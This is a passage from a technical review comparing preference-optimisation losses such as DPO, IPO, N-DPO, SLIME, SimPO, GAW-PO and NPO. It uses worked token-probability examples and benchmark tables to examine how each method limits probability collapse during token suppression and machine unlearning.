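The last term trains the model on a good text $y^*$ to keep it close to the supervised model it started from. With $\delta=2$, the hinge stops at the same margin as FTPO's clip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another version that measures the gap relative to a reference model. With a threshold of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that version stops only after the gap has grown by 10.

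The earlier three-token example shows how much the size of the cap matters. The chosen token there starts 2 logits behind the rejected one, and a bystander's logit rises faster than either. If training stops at each method's cap, the probabilities are:

| Cap | Chosen | Rejected | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2 (SLiC-HF with δ = 2, or FTPO's clip) | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| Growth of 5 (IPO, τ = 0.1) | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
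| Growth of 10 (hinge relative to a reference, β = 0.1) | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 99.3% |

A cap on the margin helps only if training reaches it before a bystander token takes over, and the margin at which that happens depends on output vectors that differ for every pair. Even a low cap may not be enough. When Paech and colleagues removed FTPO's target tether but kept the margin clip at 2, the writing score fell by 28 points.

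Paech and colleagues did not compare FTPO with IPO or SLiC-HF. On whole answers, neither has a clear advantage over DPO. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with each of IPO and DPO. Its average score on 11 benchmarks was 40.66 with IPO and 41.02 with DPO, compared with 39.86 before preference training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls the hinge surprisingly competitive, but SLiC-HF trailed DPO by 2.7 to 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four model settings that Yuan and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper on reference mismatch. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's, and corrects for the advantage of long answers. On a second benchmark, SLiC-HF trailed in three of the settings and was 1.5 points ahead in the fourth. DPO did not collapse in either paper's comparison, so these results provide little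 evidence about whether a cap would have prevented collapse.

### Methods that protect likelihood

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. Using the earlier notation, in which $s(y)$ is the growth in an answer's log-probability since training began, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s(y_c)-s(y_r)-\lambda\max(0,-s(y_c))\big]\Big)$$

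This penalty suits ordinary preference data, where the chosen answer often starts out likely. In suppression, the chosen token usually starts out unlikely, so the penalty may come too late. In the three-token example, the chosen token begins at 11.9%. After three steps, the bystander has 72.7% of the probability, but the chosen token has risen to 26.8%, so the penalty is zero.

N-DPO, which Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, presented in July, would react sooner. It adds a squared penalty on any change in the combined probability of the two answers:

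$$\mathcal{R}=\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)^2$$

The bars mean that the probabilities are normalised for length, which makes no difference for single tokens. In the example, the chosen and rejected tokens together have 99.9% of the probability at the start, 75.5% after two steps and 27.3% after three. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty rises from 0.08 after two steps to 1.7 after three. FTPO averages its tether over the non-target tokens, so in a full vocabulary the same bystander token would add almost nothing to it.

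But N-DPO, like a KL penalty, also resists harmless gains in probability for names missing from the example. Summing over all of FTPO's chosen tokens would reduce this problem.

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate and, after the slash, the average change in points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
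|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.2 / n/a | 18.8 / n/a | 4.5 / n/a |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3 / −3.3 | 26.7 / +1.1 | 5.2 / −0.7 |

DPO-Positive protected the models' abilities but did not improve their answers. In mathematics, however, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* that it raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 60.0%, although DPO reached 61.1%.

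N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. The paper reports a relative gain of over 20% in win rate for Llama, but its table gives about 15%. N-DPO also adds length normalisation, but removing only the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval results, so the penalty contributed to the gain.

Im and colleagues also found that much of DPO's damage to chosen answers was concentrated in a few tokens. In Llama, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10. N-DPO mainly reduced these large drops. It does not fully prevent collapse, since both N-DPO and DPO-Positive left most of the displaced probability in a single token in the *ECHO* experiments.

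Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect likelihood without any reference model. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_w\log\pi_\theta(y_c)+\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_r}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta\big)^p\Big]+\lambda_d\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

The first part raises the likelihood of the chosen answer. The second penalises very low probabilities for the rejected answer's tokens, so that training does not make ordinary words too improbable because they appeared in a bad answer. The third widens the gap and switches off completely when the gap reaches $m_h$ (1.5 by default).

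The penalty on low probabilities works against training meant to suppress tokens. With the default $\delta$ of 1.25, the penalty becomes substantial once a rejected token's probability falls below about 29%. If only one chosen and one rejected token mattered, the default settings would leave the rejected token at about 18%. A developer could raise $\delta$ to allow lower probabilities while still stopping a token from disappearing.

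Afanasyev and Iov tested their method on three small models that they had first fine-tuned on good answers. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an AI judge grades, followed by win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 / 7.5% | 4.92 / 11.1% | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.49 / 9.7% |
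| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 / 32.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.93 / 39.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 / 7.6% | 5.15 / 11.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME scored highest on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard, its advantage over DPO was within the margin of error for Qwen and Gemma, and DPO scored higher for Llama. On Gemma, SLIME's MT-Bench score fell to 5.21 without the likelihood term, 5.74 without the protection for rejected tokens, and 5.90 without the hard cutoff. Each variant still scored above DPO. These are single runs, but they suggest that the likelihood term mattered most, as it did for answer quality in *ECHO*.

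A likelihood term can also make a model worse. When Im and colleagues added one to DPO, Llama's win rate fell from 18.8% before training to 4.1% after. Their Llama was already a capable assistant, and the dataset's chosen answers may have been worse than its own. Afanasyev and Iov, by contrast, started from weaker models that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of data. FTPO's chosen tokens come from the model's own alternatives, so a likelihood term would probably be safer with FTPO.

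### Dropping the reference model

SimPO, the loss without a reference model that *ECHO* tested, comes from *SimPO* (2024). With $\gamma$ setting the margin, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r)-\gamma\right)$$

On a single-token pair this becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)$. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=2$, it is the softplus in FTPO's preference term. FTPO's preference loss therefore needs no reference model, and the reference model affects training only through the tethers. Dutulescu and colleagues took a more typical SimPO setting, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, from the official software. With that setting, the gradient on such a pair drops below 1% of its maximum once the chosen token leads by 0.8 logits, so SimPO would stop earlier than FTPO.

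The main argument for SimPO is that it trains the probabilities the model uses to generate text, which don't involve a reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that DPO can give the chosen answer a higher reward even though the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues report that after DPO training, the rankings by reward and by probability agree only about half the time. SimPO also saves memory in standard software, although its developers acknowledge that DPO could match this by running the reference model separately.

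Yuan and colleagues trace the mismatch to what they call premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference model's gap between "Nadia" and "Elara" is −3, and the trained model's gap has risen to −1. "Elara" is still 2.7 times as likely as "Nadia", but at $\beta=1$ DPO's push has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. With the reference gap set to zero, the push would be 0.73. A better reference model does not remove the problem, since even one already trained with SimPO preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

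Their remedy, which treats the reference gap as zero for such pairs, scored on average 41% higher than DPO in relative terms. In an ablation on two Llama models, this change alone accounted for 4.7 of the 8.9 points gained over DPO. Most of the rest came from using the SimPO-trained model as the reference. The results therefore support using a reference model selectively rather than dropping it entirely.

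FTPO's preference term measures the gap from zero, which keeps it from being satisfied too early. But FTPO's tether can still limit learning, and a strong tether left 44% of banned patterns in place.

The evidence on SimPO is mixed. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.3 to 6.4 points in the four settings tested by Yuan and colleagues, and on two of the three models tested by Im and colleagues. On the 11 benchmarks used by Dutulescu and colleagues, it scored 40.63, slightly below DPO. SimPO lowered Gemma3-4B's Arena-Hard win rate to 0.7%, far below the starting model's. *ECHO* also found that SimPO could reduce a model's answers to strings of unrelated words.

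Tuning probably explains much of these differences. Dutulescu and colleagues had to double SimPO's published learning rate before their model learned anything, while Afanasyev and Iov used the same settings for all three models. A model can improve without a reference, but the results suggest that SimPO is more sensitive to poorly chosen settings.

Reference logits can also be useful without a tether. Oh and colleagues use them to predict where training is taking the model:

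$$\hat y=y+\lambda\,(y-y^{\text{ref}})$$

They then use the predicted logits to calculate how hard to push, so the push weakens before the damage occurs. For a single-token pair with their default $\lambda$ of 0.5, this makes DPO's push fade as though the gap had grown 1.5 times as much as it has. After the gap has grown by 20 logits at $\beta=0.1$, 9% of the initial push would remain instead of 24%.

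Across three models and two mathematics tests, this raised DPO's average accuracy from 61.1% to 62.3%. The largest improvement was for SimPER, a method that normally has no reference model, which went from 61.9% to 64.5%. SimPER already worked slightly better than DPO without a reference, but it still benefited from one.

### Weakening the penalty on rejected tokens

A rejected answer usually contains many good tokens, such as correct steps in a calculation, and DPO penalises them along with the mistakes. Dutulescu and colleagues reduce this penalty where it would interfere with learning the chosen answer. Their method, GAW-PO, published in October 2026, compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of its paired chosen answer and with the average over all chosen answers. If $s_t$ is the larger of the two inner products, the token's weight in the DPO loss is

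$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A token whose gradient points in the same direction as the preferred behaviour gets a low weight. The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the weights are between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore gets a lighter penalty than under DPO.

The benefit appeared when $\beta$ was small. Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with DPO and GAW-PO at $\beta$ values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The two methods behaved similarly at the higher values. DPO did best at about 0.02, was clearly behind GAW-PO at 0.01, and had lost almost all its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell, from 41.99 at 0.1 to 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO's best result in the sweep.

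Both methods used the same reference model, so the reference can't explain the difference. The careful choice of weights can't explain most of it either. At $\beta=0.002$, giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average of 45.73, and random weights produced 44.46. Roughly halving the penalty therefore prevented most of the damage. The gradient comparison added 2.1 points over equal weights, and more than half of that gain came from one coding benchmark.

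The formula suggests why a lighter penalty helps. With a weight $w$ on the rejected token of a single-token pair, the softmax denominator $Z$ no longer cancels, and the quantity that training increases is

$$y_c-w\,y_r-(1-w)\log Z+\text{constant}$$

The remaining $\log Z$ term pushes down every other token in proportion to its probability. A weight of 0.5 would slow the bystander in the three-token example but not stop it. If we ignore how the push fades with $\beta$, the hidden state would move at 94% of DPO's speed at the start, 42% after two steps and 14% after three.

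This is a promising idea for suppression because the loss itself resists runaway tokens, without an extra penalty. The full GAW-PO method would be less useful for this purpose. With only one rejected token, the fraction in the weight formula is always 1 or −1, so the weight can only be 0.27 or 0.73. A fixed weight would be simpler and would avoid the gradient comparisons, which took 63 GPU-hours.

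The learning rate may also have contributed to DPO's collapse in the sweep, since it was ten times the highest rate that Yuan and colleagues tried. Both methods used the same rate, so the comparison is fair, but DPO might have tolerated a smaller $\beta$ at a lower rate. In the main benchmark comparison, GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's, which makes its lead of about one point hard to interpret.

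### Suppressing text in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records. The simplest method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text. For a single token, it pushes the logit down with strength $1-p_r$, where $p_r$ is the token's probability. So the push is strongest when the probability is near zero, and the loss has no minimum where training could settle.

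*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "catastrophic collapse" for the result of gradient ascent, in which a model's usefulness quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into repeated words or gibberish. The paper proves that in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer:

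$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. If the answer's log-probability has fallen by $d$ since training began, the weight is

$$W=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta d}}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.76 when the answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, 0.24 after 20 and 0.01 after 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the same simple classifier, the model's weights diverge under NPO only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO slows the divergence by using the reference model to measure how far the answer's probability has fallen, but this does not keep the probabilities of other text from changing.

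Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which Llama-2-7B-chat has learned facts about 200 invented authors and must forget those about some of them. They measured forgetting with a statistical test that compared the model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the facts to be forgotten. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss, which trains on the facts the model should keep, passed the test and preserved most of the model's usefulness.

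The retain loss protected other knowledge, and up to a point, giving it more weight also improved forgetting, perhaps because it preserved the form of a normal answer while NPO removed the facts. With enough weight on the retain loss, the combined method could forget 50% or even 90% of the authors. Gradient ascent did not achieve comparable results with either a retain loss or a KL penalty, even though the KL penalty kept the model near the reference on the retained facts. A safeguard on other text may therefore be too weak if the suppression loss stays at full strength.

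Later papers slightly overstate NPO's protection. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to a lower bound on the loss, but DPO's loss also has a lower bound, and DPO can still ruin a model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives a better explanation, the shrinking weight, but says that it prevents unbounded optimisation. According to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the model's parameters keep moving away, only far more slowly.

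NPO has another disadvantage for overused words. It specifies no replacement, so nothing reduces the squeezing effect. Training towards a single replacement can also cause problems. On TOFU, models that learned to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors began to give the same answer to common-sense questions. FTPO's varied chosen tokens should make this kind of overgeneralisation less likely.

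### What each method limits

Raheja and Pochhi classify preference methods partly by whether they use a reference model. Knowing what a method limits is more useful for predicting collapse, because DPO, N-DPO and FTPO all use a reference model but in very different ways.

| What the method limits | Methods | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between chosen and rejected | IPO, SLiC-HF, FTPO's margin clip | A bystander overtakes both tokens before the gap reaches its limit |
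| The absolute likelihood of the answers | DPO-Positive, N-DPO, SLIME | The model changes in contexts outside the training examples |
| The penalty on rejected text | GAW-PO, NPO | The push weakens but never stops |
| Distance from the reference model | FTPO's tethers, KL penalties | The model changes in ways that the chosen measure of distance barely registers |

DPO and SimPO set no firm limit on any of these, but their gradient shrinks as the gap grows. SLIME also belongs partly in the first row, because its gap term drops to zero once the gap reaches a fixed margin.

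One limit can also catch failures that another misses. FTPO combines a cap on the gap with a measure of distance, but it averages that distance over tokens, so a single runaway token barely changes it. N-DPO's penalty would catch that token during training, because the probability it gains usually comes from the chosen and rejected tokens. Adding such a penalty to FTPO, summed over all the chosen tokens, would take almost no extra computation, since the software already has both models' logits at that position.
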